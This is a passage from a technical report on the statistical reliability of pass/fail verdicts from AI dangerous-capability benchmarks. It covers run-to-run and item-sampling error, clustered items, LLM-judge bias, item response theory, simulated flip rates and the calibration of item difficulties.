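Ye cites some evidence from real models, a finding by Zhou and colleagues on coding problems that the models attempted repeatedly. Intervals that treated every run as a separate item were about twice as wide as they should have been for the fixed set of problems, and about half as wide as they should have been for new problems. Variance is proportional to the square of an interval's width, so the first result implies that *W* was about a quarter of *m*(1 − *m*) and *B* about three quarters.

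If the hard subset of SWE-bench Verified divides in the same way, ten runs on 45 tasks give Sonnet 4.6's score a standard error of about 6.6 points. The 95% interval would be roughly 35–61%, nearly as wide as the wider of the two intervals given earlier. Running each task ten times would have removed only a small part of the error that matters for a verdict on software tasks in general.

Other benchmarks benefit more from repetition. Wang uses the example of a model that solves half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. When two models take separate sets of this size, the standard error of the difference between them is about 6 points. Averaging over many runs lowers it to about 4, which removes roughly half the variance. Also giving both models the same problems lowers it to 1–2 points, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. A comparison with a fixed cut score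 cannot gain this last reduction, because the cut score does not change with the difficulty of the problems sampled.

### Items that overlap

The formula also assumes that each item is an independent draw. But many benchmarks contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage or several bugs from one software project. A model that does well on one item in a group is likely to do well on the others, so each additional item adds less information.

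Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ, where *k* is the number of items from each source and ρ is the correlation between results on items from the same source. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective number of items, which equals the actual number when ρ is zero and falls to the number of sources when ρ is one.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this prediction on GSM-Symbolic, which produces many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. A small mathematics model attempted each problem 64 times, and each simulated evaluation used 16 of those attempts. The standard deviation of the model's score across draws was 2.7 points when the 100 problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The correlation between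 variants of the same template was 0.74, so the 100 problems from 10 templates were equivalent to about 13 independent problems.

Evaluators who ignore the grouping of items by template can't tell from the width of a confidence interval whether it is reliable. In Qiu's test, the ordinary 95% interval was about 13.5 points wide whether the items came from 100 templates or 10. It contained the true score in 99% of draws from 100 templates but only 51% of draws from 10.

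The textbook design effect predicted that the standard deviation would be 2.77 times as large with 10 templates as with one problem per template, but the measured ratio was 3.52. Most of the difference arose because the draws with one problem per template used a large share of the finite bank's templates, which made their scores steadier than they would be with an unlimited bank. Qiu's prediction after correcting for this was 3.49.

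The effect is much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software projects. Across 129 systems with published results, the median correlation between tasks from the same project was only 0.034. Scores on 40 tasks drawn at random had a typical standard deviation of 7.1 points. When the 40 tasks came from two projects, it was 9.0 points, so those scores were about as precise as scores on 26 random tasks. Much of this correlation arose because some projects had harder tasks than others.

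If an evaluator draws items one by one at random from a bank, the form needs no design-effect correction. The earlier formula gives the correct scatter around the bank score, even if the bank is full of near-duplicates. The correction matters when the evaluator draws whole groups, or when the conclusion extends beyond the bank. For a claim about software in general, 12 projects are a small sample no matter how many tasks each provides. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* reports that allowing for groups can more than triple the standard error on popular benchmarks.

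Items can also overlap without an obvious common source, for example because several questions need the same laboratory technique. If results on any two items have a correlation of ρ after allowing for the model's general ability, *n* items provide as much information about that ability as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent items. This number can never exceed 1/ρ. An informal fit to the answers of about 70 models on Omni-MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, gave a ρ of about 0.0008. At that ρ, a 40-item form would lose only 3% of its information, but 1,000 items would provide only as much information as about 560 independent ones. ρ is also hard to estimate from few items. With 200 items, the error in the estimate was almost as large as ρ itself.

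### From score error to verdict error

A score error changes the verdict only if it moves the score across the cut. In the bank where the model's answers never vary, the model with a bank score of 55% averages 22 correct answers on a 40-item form, with a standard deviation of three. It is wrongly cleared if it gets 19 or fewer. The boundary of 19.5 is 2.5 answers, or 0.84 standard deviations, below the average, and about 20% of a normal distribution lies below that point. The flip rate is then 32%.

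A model equally far below the cut has a higher wrong-side rate. With a bank score of 45%, it averages 18 correct answers and is wrongly restricted if it gets 20 or more. The boundary between 19 and 20 is only 1.5 answers above that average, so the wrong-side rate is about 31%. The rate is higher because a score exactly at the cut counts as crossing it. This matters more on a short form, where any single score has a noticeable probability, than on a long form, where that probability is much smaller.

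These calculations require the bank score, which the evaluator does not know. In 1976, Subkoviak published a method used in educational testing to estimate decision consistency from a single test. Several other methods followed, and the best known is Livingston and Lewis's from 1995.

Their method first finds a distribution of true scores that, together with random error, would produce the whole group's observed scores. For each possible true score, the binomial distribution gives the probability π of reaching the cut. A person whose true score is above the cut is classified correctly with probability π, and a person below it with probability 1 − π. Two forms of the test classify a person the same way with probability π² + (1 − π)². Averaging these probabilities over the distribution of true scores gives the group's classification accuracy and decision consistency.

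For one test taker, the last expression is one minus the flip rate. Like the single-run formula, the binomial step assumes that the items are a random sample from a large bank. The method therefore addresses the right kind of error, but its results are averages over a group. Suppose a developer tests ten models, nine of them far from the cut and one with a wrong-side rate of 20%. The average accuracy is 98%, but someone deciding whether to release the tenth model needs to know its own accuracy, which is 80%.

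Language models rarely form a natural group. An evaluator can raise the average accuracy of the verdicts by adding weak old models that score far below the cutoff. This average is useful for judging a testing policy over many releases, but a verdict on one model needs an estimate of accuracy for scores near that model's own.

### Why dependability is not a probability

Generalizability theory takes a broader approach. It divides the variation in scores among its possible sources, such as the test takers, the items and the graders, and estimates how much each contributes. Its dependability index for a cut score, Φ(λ), compares the average squared distance of true scores from the cut λ with that of observed scores. If the true scores have mean μ and variance *T*, and the error variance is *E*, then

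Φ(λ) = (*T* + (μ − λ)²) / (*T* + (μ − λ)² + *E*).

The index runs from zero to one and rises as the error shrinks, but it is not the probability of a correct verdict. Suppose a group of models has an average bank score of 50%, exactly at the cut, and a standard deviation of 10 points. On a 40-item form with one run per item, the error variance is about 0.00625, so the index is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.00625), or 0.62. If the scores and errors follow normal distributions, about 79% of the verdicts are correct. If all the models were almost exactly at the cut, the index would be close to zero, but about half the verdicts would still be correct by chance.

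Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, compared these statistics on data with known correct answers. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions and gave each question a checklist of ten claims. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged which claims each answer contained. The answers correspond to test takers and the claims to items. The judge returned usable results for 180 answers and was wrong about 4.7% of the claims.

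The cut is the minimum number of the ten claims an answer had to contain. The table shows the results for cuts of four to seven.

| Statistic | 4 claims | 5 claims | 6 claims | 7 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the judge's verdicts that were correct | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy, judge's grading | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy, perfect grading | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
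| Dependability index, judge's grading | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Dependability index, perfect grading | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

With perfect grading, every verdict on these ten claims is correct, yet the dependability index is only 0.54 to 0.68. In a simulation with known true scores, a Livingston–Lewis-type accuracy estimate was within 0.02 of the true accuracy at every cutoff score, while the index was off by 0.14 to 0.25.

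The Livingston–Lewis figures are also well below one with perfect grading, but for a different reason. The method treats the ten claims as a sample from a larger set and estimates how often the verdict would match the verdict from the full set. Zhu considers this a mistake when checking the judge, because the aim there is to find out whether it graded these ten claims correctly. Someone studying the choice of items, however, needs exactly this estimate. It implies that a ten-item sample would give 15–25% of the answers the wrong verdict even if the grader never made an error.

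Zhu also tested KR-20, a common measure of how consistently a set of items ranks test takers. It was 0.522 with the judge's grading and 0.523 with perfect grading, so it could not be used to detect the judge's mistakes. In simulations with the same rate of grading errors, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. A high value may therefore mean only that the evaluator tested a very mixed group.

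### Errors that more items cannot remove

Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade automatically, but a person or another AI model has to assess a plan for acquiring a pathogen. If one AI judge grades every answer, its peculiarities affect scores across the whole test. For example, it might give higher scores to answers written in the style of certain models. Adding items doesn't remove this bias, because the same judge grades them too.

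Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured the reliability of comparisons between AI systems using 350,000 judgments of answers to open-ended questions, most of them from public benchmarks. Reliability here is the variance of real differences between systems (*S*) divided by *S* plus error variance. Part of the error comes from particular judges favouring particular systems (variance *J*). This part shrinks with more judges but not with more items. With one judge and unlimited items, reliability therefore approaches *S*/(*S* + *J*).

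With six current judges as the reference group, this ceiling was 0.80 on the benchmark MT-Bench and between 0.83 and 0.93 on the other three sets of questions. Adding three more judges, one of them deliberately weak, lowered the range to 0.60–0.79. A reliability of 0.8 is a common minimum. On MT-Bench, a single current judge could not quite reach that minimum with any number of items, but five judges could with 30 items graded three times each.

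The ceiling depends on the grading method. In a matched comparison, it rose from 0.62 to 0.80 when judges used MT-Bench's own instructions, with a finer scale and some reference answers. It rose to 0.99 when judges instead chose the better of two answers, although that estimate came from only 11 systems. Pairwise judging introduced an order bias, with a system winning 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Evaluators can cancel much of this bias by presenting each pair in both orders. A developer could apply pairwise judging to a threshold by comparing the model's answers with a fixed set of expert answers.

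A benchmark can be less reliable for deciding whether a system passes a threshold than for ranking systems. If a judge is equally generous to every system, the ranking stays the same, but the scores rise and some may cross the cutoff. Zhu's judge accepted 10.4% of the claims that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. With these error rates, a model that truly succeeded on 47% of items would average about 52%. If the cutoff were 50%, adding more items would make the wrong verdict more likely, because the model's score would tend to fall closer to 52%.

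The software around a model can impose a similar limit. An AI agent works through a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied generalizability theory to 22 agent benchmarks. The benchmarks ranked fixed combinations of model and scaffold reliably, with coefficients of 0.94 to 0.99. For ranking models regardless of scaffold, the coefficients ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised these by at most 0.10, because the benchmarks included so few scaffolds. A verdict that covers what attackers could do with their own scaffold therefore needs tests with several scaffolds.

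The wording of the items can have the same effect. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that percent-correct scoring treats errors as random and unrelated to ability, while AI models respond systematically to phrasing and context. Each question in a benchmark usually has only one wording. If the effects of wording differ from item to item and average out to zero, they become part of *B*, and adding items reduces their effect on the score. But if all the items share a format that a model handles badly, the model's bank score is too low, and every form drawn from the bank is likely to understate what the model can do.

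## How item response theory describes difficulty spread

Sampling theory takes each item's chance of a correct answer as given. Item response theory (IRT) calculates that chance from the AI model's ability and the item's properties. An evaluator can then work out what ability a percentage score represents and how this changes when a test form has easier, harder or more varied items.

### Three formulas for a correct answer

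In the Rasch model, the simplest version of IRT, items differ only in difficulty. An AI model with ability θ answers an item of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − *b*))).

The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the model's ability, θ, and the item's difficulty, *b*. Both are measured in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds. The chance is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one logit higher, 88% at two logits and 95% at three. If all the items in a bank had the same difficulty, a model that scored 55% on the bank would have an ability only 0.2 logits above that difficulty.

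The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, as on the Celsius scale. Adding one logit to every ability and difficulty does not change any prediction, so an ability of 2 is not twice an ability of 1.

Some items separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others. The two-parameter model allows for this by multiplying θ − *b* by the item's discrimination, *a*. The curve relating ability to the chance of success has a slope of *a*/4 where θ = *b*, so a higher *a* makes it steeper there.

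The three-parameter model adds a floor, *c*, for lucky guesses:

P(correct) = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

On a multiple-choice question with four options, *c* might be about 0.25. The table shows the chance of success on four items, all with a difficulty of 1.

| Ability | Rasch model | Two-parameter, *a* = 0.5 | Two-parameter, *a* = 2 | Three-parameter, *a* = 1, *c* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
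| −1 | 12% | 27% | 2% | 34% |
| 0 | 27% | 38% | 12% | 45% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 73% | 62% | 88% | 80% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% | 98% | 91% |

With a guessing floor, an item's difficulty is the ability at which the chance of a correct answer is halfway between the floor and 100%, or 62.5% for a four-option question. This affects cut scores. If all the questions on a four-option form are equally difficult, a model with an ability 0.69 logits below that difficulty would average 50%. On open-ended questions of the same difficulty, it would average only 33%.

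### Expected scores and information

The test characteristic curve gives the expected score at each ability, which is the sum of the chances of success on all the items. In *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, Baker (2001) works through a four-item test on which a test taker of ability 1 has chances of 73%, 57%, 69% and 62%, so the expected score is 2.61 out of 4, or about 65%. The same calculation for a whole bank gives the bank score.

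The information function shows how precisely a form can measure a given ability. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the information. In the two-parameter model, each item contributes *a*²P(1 − P), and the form's information is the sum over its items.

An item's information is the square of its curve's slope divided by the variance of the answer. In the Rasch model, the slope and the variance both equal P(1 − P), so the information does too. It is largest when P is one half, so an item is most informative about models whose ability is close to its difficulty. The answer is also least predictable there, but the benefit of the steeper curve outweighs the extra noise. Far from the item's difficulty, nearly all models of similar ability give the same answer, so the item does little to distinguish them.

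A Rasch item provides 0.25 units of information about a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty, 0.20 if the two differ by one logit, and 0.045 if they differ by three. Forty items whose difficulty equals a model's ability measure that ability with a standard error of 0.32 logits. If all 40 were three logits too hard, the standard error would be 0.74.

Guessing reduces the information an item provides because a correct answer may be luck. In one of Baker's examples, an item one logit above the test taker's ability contributes 0.34 units of information without guessing, but only 0.14 when guessing gives a 20% chance of a correct answer.

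### Why a fixed percentage is not a fixed capability

If every item on form A has a difficulty of 0 and every item on form B has a difficulty of −0.5, a score of 50% corresponds to an ability of 0 on form A and −0.5 on form B. A model with an ability of −0.25 would average 44% on form A and 56% on form B. With the danger threshold set at 50%, the model would usually score below it on form A, the harder form, and above it on form B.

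The required ability still differs by half a logit when item difficulty varies within each form, provided it varies in the same way on both. A difference of this size can also arise by chance when evaluators draw both forms from the same bank. If difficulties follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one logit, two random 40-item forms differ in average difficulty by at least half a logit about 3% of the time. With a standard deviation of two logits, the figure is about 26%.

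Small revisions to a test can also change the ability needed to reach a given score. If the 42 original tasks in Anthropic's hard subset of SWE-bench Verified were equally difficult and the three added later were two logits harder, the ability needed to score 50% would have risen by about 0.1 logits.

*Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes cases in which evaluators can't simply give every model the same items. Hospitals may test models on patient data they are not allowed to share. In security testing, evaluators often adjust attacks to each model, so two models' average attack success rates may reflect attacks of different difficulty. IRT can put such results on a common scale if the evaluator has good estimates of the items' difficulties, but estimating them well requires answers from many models.

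### How spread flattens the curve

A model of ability 0 has an expected score of 50% on a test form with two items of difficulty 0. Raising the model's ability by one logit raises the expected score to 73%. If the items instead have difficulties of −3 and 3, the expected score again starts at 50%, but the same improvement raises it only to 55%, because the model was already likely to get the easy item right and is still unlikely to get the hard one right.

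In the Rasch model, the slope of a single item's curve is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. The expected percentage is the average of these chances, so the slope of the test characteristic curve is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), which is also the within-item variance *W* from sampling theory. At a bank score of *m*, *W* = *m*(1 − *m*) − *B*, where *B* is the variance between items, so a larger *B* makes the curve flatter. In the two-parameter model, the slope is the average of *a* × *p*(1 − *p*), and a wide spread of difficulty flattens the curve in much the same way.

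The table shows the effect for Rasch items with normally distributed difficulties. The bank is large, the form has 40 items, each run once, and the cut is 50%. The middle columns describe a model whose ability is half a logit above the level that corresponds to the cut. The last column shows how far above that level a model's ability must be to score 55% on the bank.

| Difficulty spread (logits) | Slope at the cut (points per logit) | Bank score, 0.5 logits above the cut | Standard error | Wrong-side rate | Lead needed for a 55% bank score |
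|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 62.2% | 7.7 points | 4% | 0.20 logits |
| 1 | 20.7 | 60.2% | 7.7 points | 7% | 0.24 logits |
| 2 | 15.1 | 57.5% | 7.8 points | 13% | 0.33 logits |
| 3 | 11.5 | 55.7% | 7.9 points | 19% | 0.44 logits |

The standard error hardly changes, as sampling theory predicts for a single run, but the wrong-side rate rises from 4% to 19% because the same lead in ability puts the bank score closer to the cut. For a model with a bank score of 55%, however, the wrong-side rate is about 21% in every row. A model tested on the widest bank needs more than twice the lead in ability to reach that score.

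The effect of difficulty spread therefore depends on whether the bank score or the model's ability is held fixed. When an evaluator has one bank and wants to know how often a random form will disagree with a given bank score, the spread makes no difference if each item is run once. A developer choosing between two banks to test the same model will get fewer wrong verdicts from the bank with the narrower spread, provided that both cuts represent the same ability and lie near the middle of their banks.

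Part of the extra error in a widely spread bank comes from drawing an easy or hard form by chance, and the rest comes from having fewer items close to the model's ability. With a spread of two logits, a raw score near the cut on a random 40-item form has a standard error equivalent to 0.52 logits of ability. Adjusting for the known difficulties of the form's items, as in equating, lowers this to 0.41. The error is still above the 0.32 logits possible with no spread, because the adjustment can't make items far from the model's ability more informative.

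The link between the slope and *W* holds only if *p* is the chance of success over repeated runs. Many IRT analyses use only one answer per model per item. Their curves may partly describe differences between models of similar ability that might each give the same answer every time. Spread estimated from single answers could therefore be much smaller than spread estimated from repeated runs. In the coding results that Ye cites, about three quarters of the variance was between items. If difficulties were normally distributed, this would imply a Rasch spread of roughly six logits at a score of 50%.

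Spread also has to be interpreted together with discrimination. A bank with a spread of 1 and a discrimination of 2 gives the same scores as a bank with a spread of 2 and a discrimination of 1, if abilities are also doubled for the second bank. The Rasch model fixes the unit by setting every discrimination to 1, but two-parameter analyses usually fix it by setting the standard deviation of ability to 1. Published spreads are comparable only if they use the same unit.

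### What a wide spread is good for

A bank with a narrow spread of difficulty has a steeper curve than one with a wide spread only for models within about two logits of the average difficulty. Beyond that, the wide bank's curve is steeper. At three logits from the average, a bank with no spread has a slope of 4.5 points per logit, compared with 7.8 for a bank with a spread of two logits.

A wide spread of item difficulties is useful when evaluators do not know a new model's ability in advance or want to follow several generations of models on one scale. A narrow set of items may be too hard for one generation and too easy for the next. Its difficulties also have to be centered near the level of ability that is dangerous, and a developer who is not sure what that level is might cluster all the items around the wrong one.

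School testing has the same trade-off. Baker distinguishes broad-range tests, whose item difficulties are spread evenly over the scale, from screening tests, whose item difficulties are close to a cutoff. A school might use a screening test to decide who receives a scholarship or remedial teaching. The ideal screening test would have every item at the cutoff, but item banks rarely contain enough items of one difficulty.

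A modest spread in item difficulty only slightly reduces the information a test provides at its cutoff. Baker's first attempt at a screening test has ten items with difficulties from −1.8 to 0, around a cutoff of −1. By his formula, it provides about 3.5 units of information at the cutoff. Moving all ten items to exactly −1 would raise this only to about 4.0. A second version has tightly clustered items and higher discriminations, averaging about 1.8 instead of 1.25, and provides about 7.9 units. Most of the improvement comes from the higher discriminations.

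Precision near the threshold matters most for a dangerous-capability verdict, which favours a test whose items are close to the threshold in difficulty. A wider spread of difficulty becomes more valuable when the developer also wants to know how far below the threshold a cleared model is, for example to decide how soon to test its successor.

### Average accuracy or latent trait

Jo and Wilson argue that every benchmark score depends on a theory of capability, which is usually unstated. Reporting a percentage treats capability as average accuracy and every item as equally informative. Item response theory (IRT) treats capability as a latent trait, a quantity that produces the answers but can't be observed directly. Jo and Wilson consider neither theory right in general, since each requires different assumptions and data.

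Average accuracy over the item bank needs the fewest assumptions. It is defined whether or not the answers follow a logistic curve, and it can be compared directly with a rule written as a percentage. But it depends on which items are in the bank. Adding a hundred easy items would raise every model's average accuracy without making any model more capable.

The two views nearly coincide in the Rasch model, where the number of correct answers contains all the information a form provides about ability. Two AI models with the same score on the same form therefore get the same ability estimate, no matter which items they answered correctly. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, argues that an average score is justified only if this property holds, so evaluators should check the fit of the Rasch model before trusting averages. This is true when the average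 is used to measure a latent trait, but an evaluator who only wants to know an AI model's accuracy across a defined bank doesn't need the Rasch model.

In the two-parameter model, items with higher discrimination count more toward the ability estimate, so models with the same score can get different estimates. Suppose a test has four items with a difficulty of 0, two with a discrimination of 2 and two with a discrimination of 0.5. One model answers only the first pair correctly, and another answers only the second pair correctly. Both score 50%, but the most likely ability is 0.86 for the first model and −0.86 for the second. Both models therefore reach a threshold of 50% correct, but only the first reaches a threshold set at an ability of 0.

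A model can also score the same on two sets of items but have a different estimated ability on each. When Jo and Wilson tested seven open-weight models, a small Qwen model was equally accurate at sorting words into categories and recognising sarcasm. Its estimated ability was lower on the sarcasm task because the word-sorting questions were harder. Overall, though, accuracy and estimated ability ranked the models in much the same order.

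Weighting items by discrimination is risky when the purpose is to detect danger, because an item can separate strong models from weak ones very well and have little to do with causing harm. Baker points out that an item's difficulty and discrimination do not show whether it measures the intended ability. The Rasch school would discard items that don't fit the statistical model, because equal discrimination gives the scale a consistent unit, while others would keep them and let discrimination vary. Discarding such an item from a weapons or hacking test could remove a step that the threat model depends on.

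Other theories treat capability as a set of separate skills. Jo and Wilson describe models in which test takers can answer an item reliably only if they have every skill it requires, such as both addition and subtraction for 3 + 4 − 1. Such models may suit a dangerous procedure in which one missing step prevents the harm, but the evaluator has to specify in advance which skills each item needs.

Jo and Wilson also discuss two objections to basing evaluations on such theories. Some engineers use benchmarks only as quick guides to progress, and a simple average may be enough for them. Others care mainly about whether scores predict real outcomes, such as safety incidents. Jo and Wilson accept both uses but want evaluators to state their assumptions, because people often reuse scores for unintended purposes. An example is applying a release threshold to scores from a benchmark, if its makers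 designed it only to compare models.

### One ability or several

The basic IRT models give each AI model a single ability. This fails if one model is better at mathematics and another at programming, because their ranking then depends on the item.

The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. Truong and colleagues fitted a Rasch model to the answers of 172 language models on 22 sets of questions, giving each language model a single ability. They measured fit by the probability that the Rasch model would rate a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen incorrect one. For answers held back from the fitting, this probability averaged 0.83. It rose only to 0.87 when each language model had a separate ability for each set of questions. Adding parameters for discrimination or guessing did not improve the fit, which they thought was probably due to the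 limited number of language models.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, gave eight benchmarks of safe behaviour to up to 192 models. Statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that all items discriminate equally well between models for all eight benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities across the benchmarks, while three factors explained 77%. The researchers named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

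These results do not necessarily conflict. Truong and colleagues found that much of their predictive power came from differences in item difficulty, so a single ability score per model can predict most answers and still miss real differences between models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied conduct rather than capability, and their benchmarks partly rewarded opposite behaviour. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to do worse on a benchmark that penalised refusing harmless ones. A bank of hacking or biology questions might be closer to one-dimensional, but neither study shows that it would be. The *Conclusion* of Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook says that Rasch and two-parameter models fit AI benchmark data well, but lists the number of dimensions needed as an open question.

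Evaluators can test the assumption of a single ability more directly with AI models than with people, because a language model can answer the same question many times without remembering earlier attempts, which makes its chance of success on each item measurable. In the Rasch model, if one AI model is one logit more able than another, its odds of success are 2.7 times as high on every item. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends a less strict test that replaces the logistic curve with any rising curve. If one such curve, with one ability per model and one difficulty per item, reproduces the measured chances to within sampling error, the items support a single scale. However, deleting enough items that don't fit will nearly always produce a fit, and even a genuine fit does not show what the scale measures, which could be memorisation.

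If a bank mixes several abilities, its forms can have the same average difficulty and still give a model different expected scores. Suppose a model has an ability of 1 in attacking websites and −1 in breaking codes, and every item has a difficulty of 0. Its expected score is 56% on a form with 25 website items and 15 code-breaking items, but 44% on a form with 15 website items and 25 code-breaking items. These scores fall on opposite sides of a 50% cut.

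## What simulated test forms show

An evaluator can use the success probabilities from item response theory to simulate answers to thousands of random test forms and count how often the verdict changes. The evaluator sets the simulated model's ability and so knows the correct verdict in advance, which is never the case with a real test.

No published study appears to have compared verdicts across different test forms of a dangerous-capability benchmark, with either simulated or real answers. Such a study would draw many forms from one bank of, say, hacking tasks, apply a fixed threshold to each, and report how often the verdict changed. It would be hard for outsiders to run because developers keep many of the relevant items and some of the thresholds secret.

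### The closest published studies

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues drew random subsets of their benchmarks of safe behaviour, but measured errors in the models' scores, abilities and rankings, not changes in verdict. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) simulated verdicts for software that answers questions from retrieved documents. Its gate compares a new version with the old one, then approves the new version, sends it to review or blocks it. In the stricter of two settings, the gate held back 24–49% of versions that were no better or worse than their predecessors. These rates do not apply to a fixed cutoff, because the old version's score also contains sampling error.

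*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the error for a cut of zero, where a single harmful output counts against a model. A model that responds harmfully to 0.1% of prompts has a 73% chance of producing no harmful outputs on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts. Lowering that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 prompts, more than the 2,100 in the largest of the paper's eight prompt sets.

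*Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* reports flip rates for a fixed threshold in manufacturing. The median flip rate across 880 dimensions of manufactured parts was zero, but about 8% of the dimensions had a rate above 20% and about 5% had one above 30%, nearly all of them close to the threshold. If verdicts on AI models follow the same pattern, an average flip rate over many models would be a poor guide to the few that are close to a threshold.

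### Counting flips step by step

A simulation of test forms needs only a few steps:

1. Choose the model's ability, the number of items on a form and the cut score.
2. Draw the difficulties of the items in the bank from a chosen distribution.
3. Average the model's chance of success over the bank. This is the bank score, and its side of the cut is the right verdict.
4. Draw a form at random from the bank.
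5. For each item on the form, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and count the answer as correct if the number is below the model's chance of success.
6. Compare the share of correct answers with the cut and record the verdict.
7. Draw a second form, repeat steps 5 and 6, and record whether the two verdicts agree.

The evaluator then repeats steps 4 to 7 many times and counts the share of wrong verdicts (the wrong-side rate) and the share of pairs that disagree (the flip rate). If the true flip rate is 24%, an estimate from a thousand pairs will usually be within about three percentage points of it, and an estimate from ten thousand will usually be within one.

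In simple cases a formula gives nearly the same answer as the simulations. The example below is this report's own calculation. It uses a normal approximation and assumes a large Rasch bank with difficulties normally distributed around a mean of 0. The form has 51 items and the cut is half correct, so a model needs 26 correct answers to cross it, and no score can fall exactly at the cut because the number of items is odd. The model's ability is 0.5, half a logit above the level that gives a bank score of 50%, and it attempts each item once.

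With a difficulty spread of two logits, the model has a bank score of 57.5% and averages 29.3 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 3.5. The boundary between 25 and 26 is 1.09 standard deviations below that average. About 14% of a normal distribution lies below that point, which gives the wrong-side rate. The flip rate is 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or 24%. With a spread of one logit the two rates are 7% and 13%, and with no spread they are 4% and 7%. The exact binomial distribution gives the same rates to the nearest percent.

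The table shows results for different form lengths and model leads. A model's lead is how far its ability is above the cut. Each cell gives the wrong-side rate, then the flip rate.

| Items | Lead (logits) | No spread | Spread of 1 logit | Spread of 2 logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | 10%, 19% | 15%, 25% | 22%, 35% |
| 51 | 0.5 | 4%, 7% | 7%, 13% | 14%, 24% |
| 101 | 0.5 | 1%, 1% | 2%, 4% | 6%, 12% |
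| 201 | 0.5 | both under 1% | both under 1% | 2%, 3% |
| 51 | 0.25 | 19%, 30% | 23%, 35% | 29%, 42% |
| 51 | 1 | both under 1% | both under 1% | 1%, 3% |

The rates are the same for a model equally far below the cut, except that the error is then a needless restriction.

Distance from the cut matters more than the length of the form. Halving that distance has about the same effect as dividing the number of items by four. Offsetting spread also takes many more items. With no spread, a form of 51 items has a wrong-side rate of 4%. With a spread of two logits, it takes about 140 items to match that rate.

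*AusClinBench* (2026), which tests language models against Australian clinical policy, gives a verdict only if a model's whole confidence interval is on one side of the threshold. The leading model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, scored 92.7% on about 140 items. Its interval included both the 95% threshold and the earlier 90% threshold, so the verdict was undecided under either. If the model kept scoring 92.7%, the benchmark would need about 350 items to put the whole interval below 95%.

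In the worked case, running each item ten times reduces the wrong-side rate at a spread of two logits from 14% to 5%. With unlimited runs, the rate is still about 4%, all of it due to the choice of items.

The wrong-side rate may be much higher in real item banks. The coding results that Ye cites imply a spread of roughly six logits. With that spread and the same half-logit lead, the wrong-side rate is about 32% with one run per item and 30% with unlimited runs. However, half a logit may be an unusually small lead in such a bank, because models' abilities could also be more spread out.

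### Estimating difficulties from few models

The simulation treats the items' difficulties as known. An evaluator with a real bank has to estimate them from many models' answers, a process called calibration. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) examines how well this works. The standard methods come from school testing, where hundreds or thousands of people typically answer a few dozen items. AI benchmarks have far more items and far fewer test takers, and the models' abilities may cluster instead of following a bell curve.

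Jiang and colleagues took item properties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and simulated response matrices (tables of which AI model answered which item correctly) under three common item response theory (IRT) models. They then tried to recover the original values with four methods from recent benchmark studies: two established statistical methods, marginal maximum likelihood and Markov chain Monte Carlo; variational inference, which is a faster approximation; and a neural network. They ran 18,000 conditions in all.

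The classical methods could become impossible to run on large benchmarks. The methods that coped with large benchmarks could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when abilities were not normally distributed. These failures occurred even though the simulated answers followed an IRT model. With real answers, any mismatch between the IRT model and the data would add further error. The study did not measure verdicts based on a cutoff score, so it does not show how often such errors would change a verdict.

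*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in tests on synthetic data, the package mirt returned no result with 2,000 or 5,000 items. This can happen when nearly every model gives the same answer to an item, or when two items have almost identical patterns of answers. The package py-irt produced results, but they were substantially less accurate than those of the other methods.

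In the same tests, adding items improved the estimates of the models' abilities but barely improved the estimates of the items' difficulties. Better difficulty estimates required more models. A developer therefore can't fix a poorly calibrated item bank by writing more questions for it.

The effect on a verdict depends on whether errors in the estimated difficulties are shared across items. Suppose an evaluator sets the threshold as an ability and converts it to a percentage using the estimated difficulties. If each of 51 difficulties is independently off by about half a logit, the average is off by only 0.07 logits. If all of them are too low by a quarter of a logit, the errors do not cancel, and the evaluator would set the percentage too high. That would halve the lead in the worked case and, at a spread of two logits, raise the wrong-side rate from 14% to roughly 30%.

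### Averages over different items

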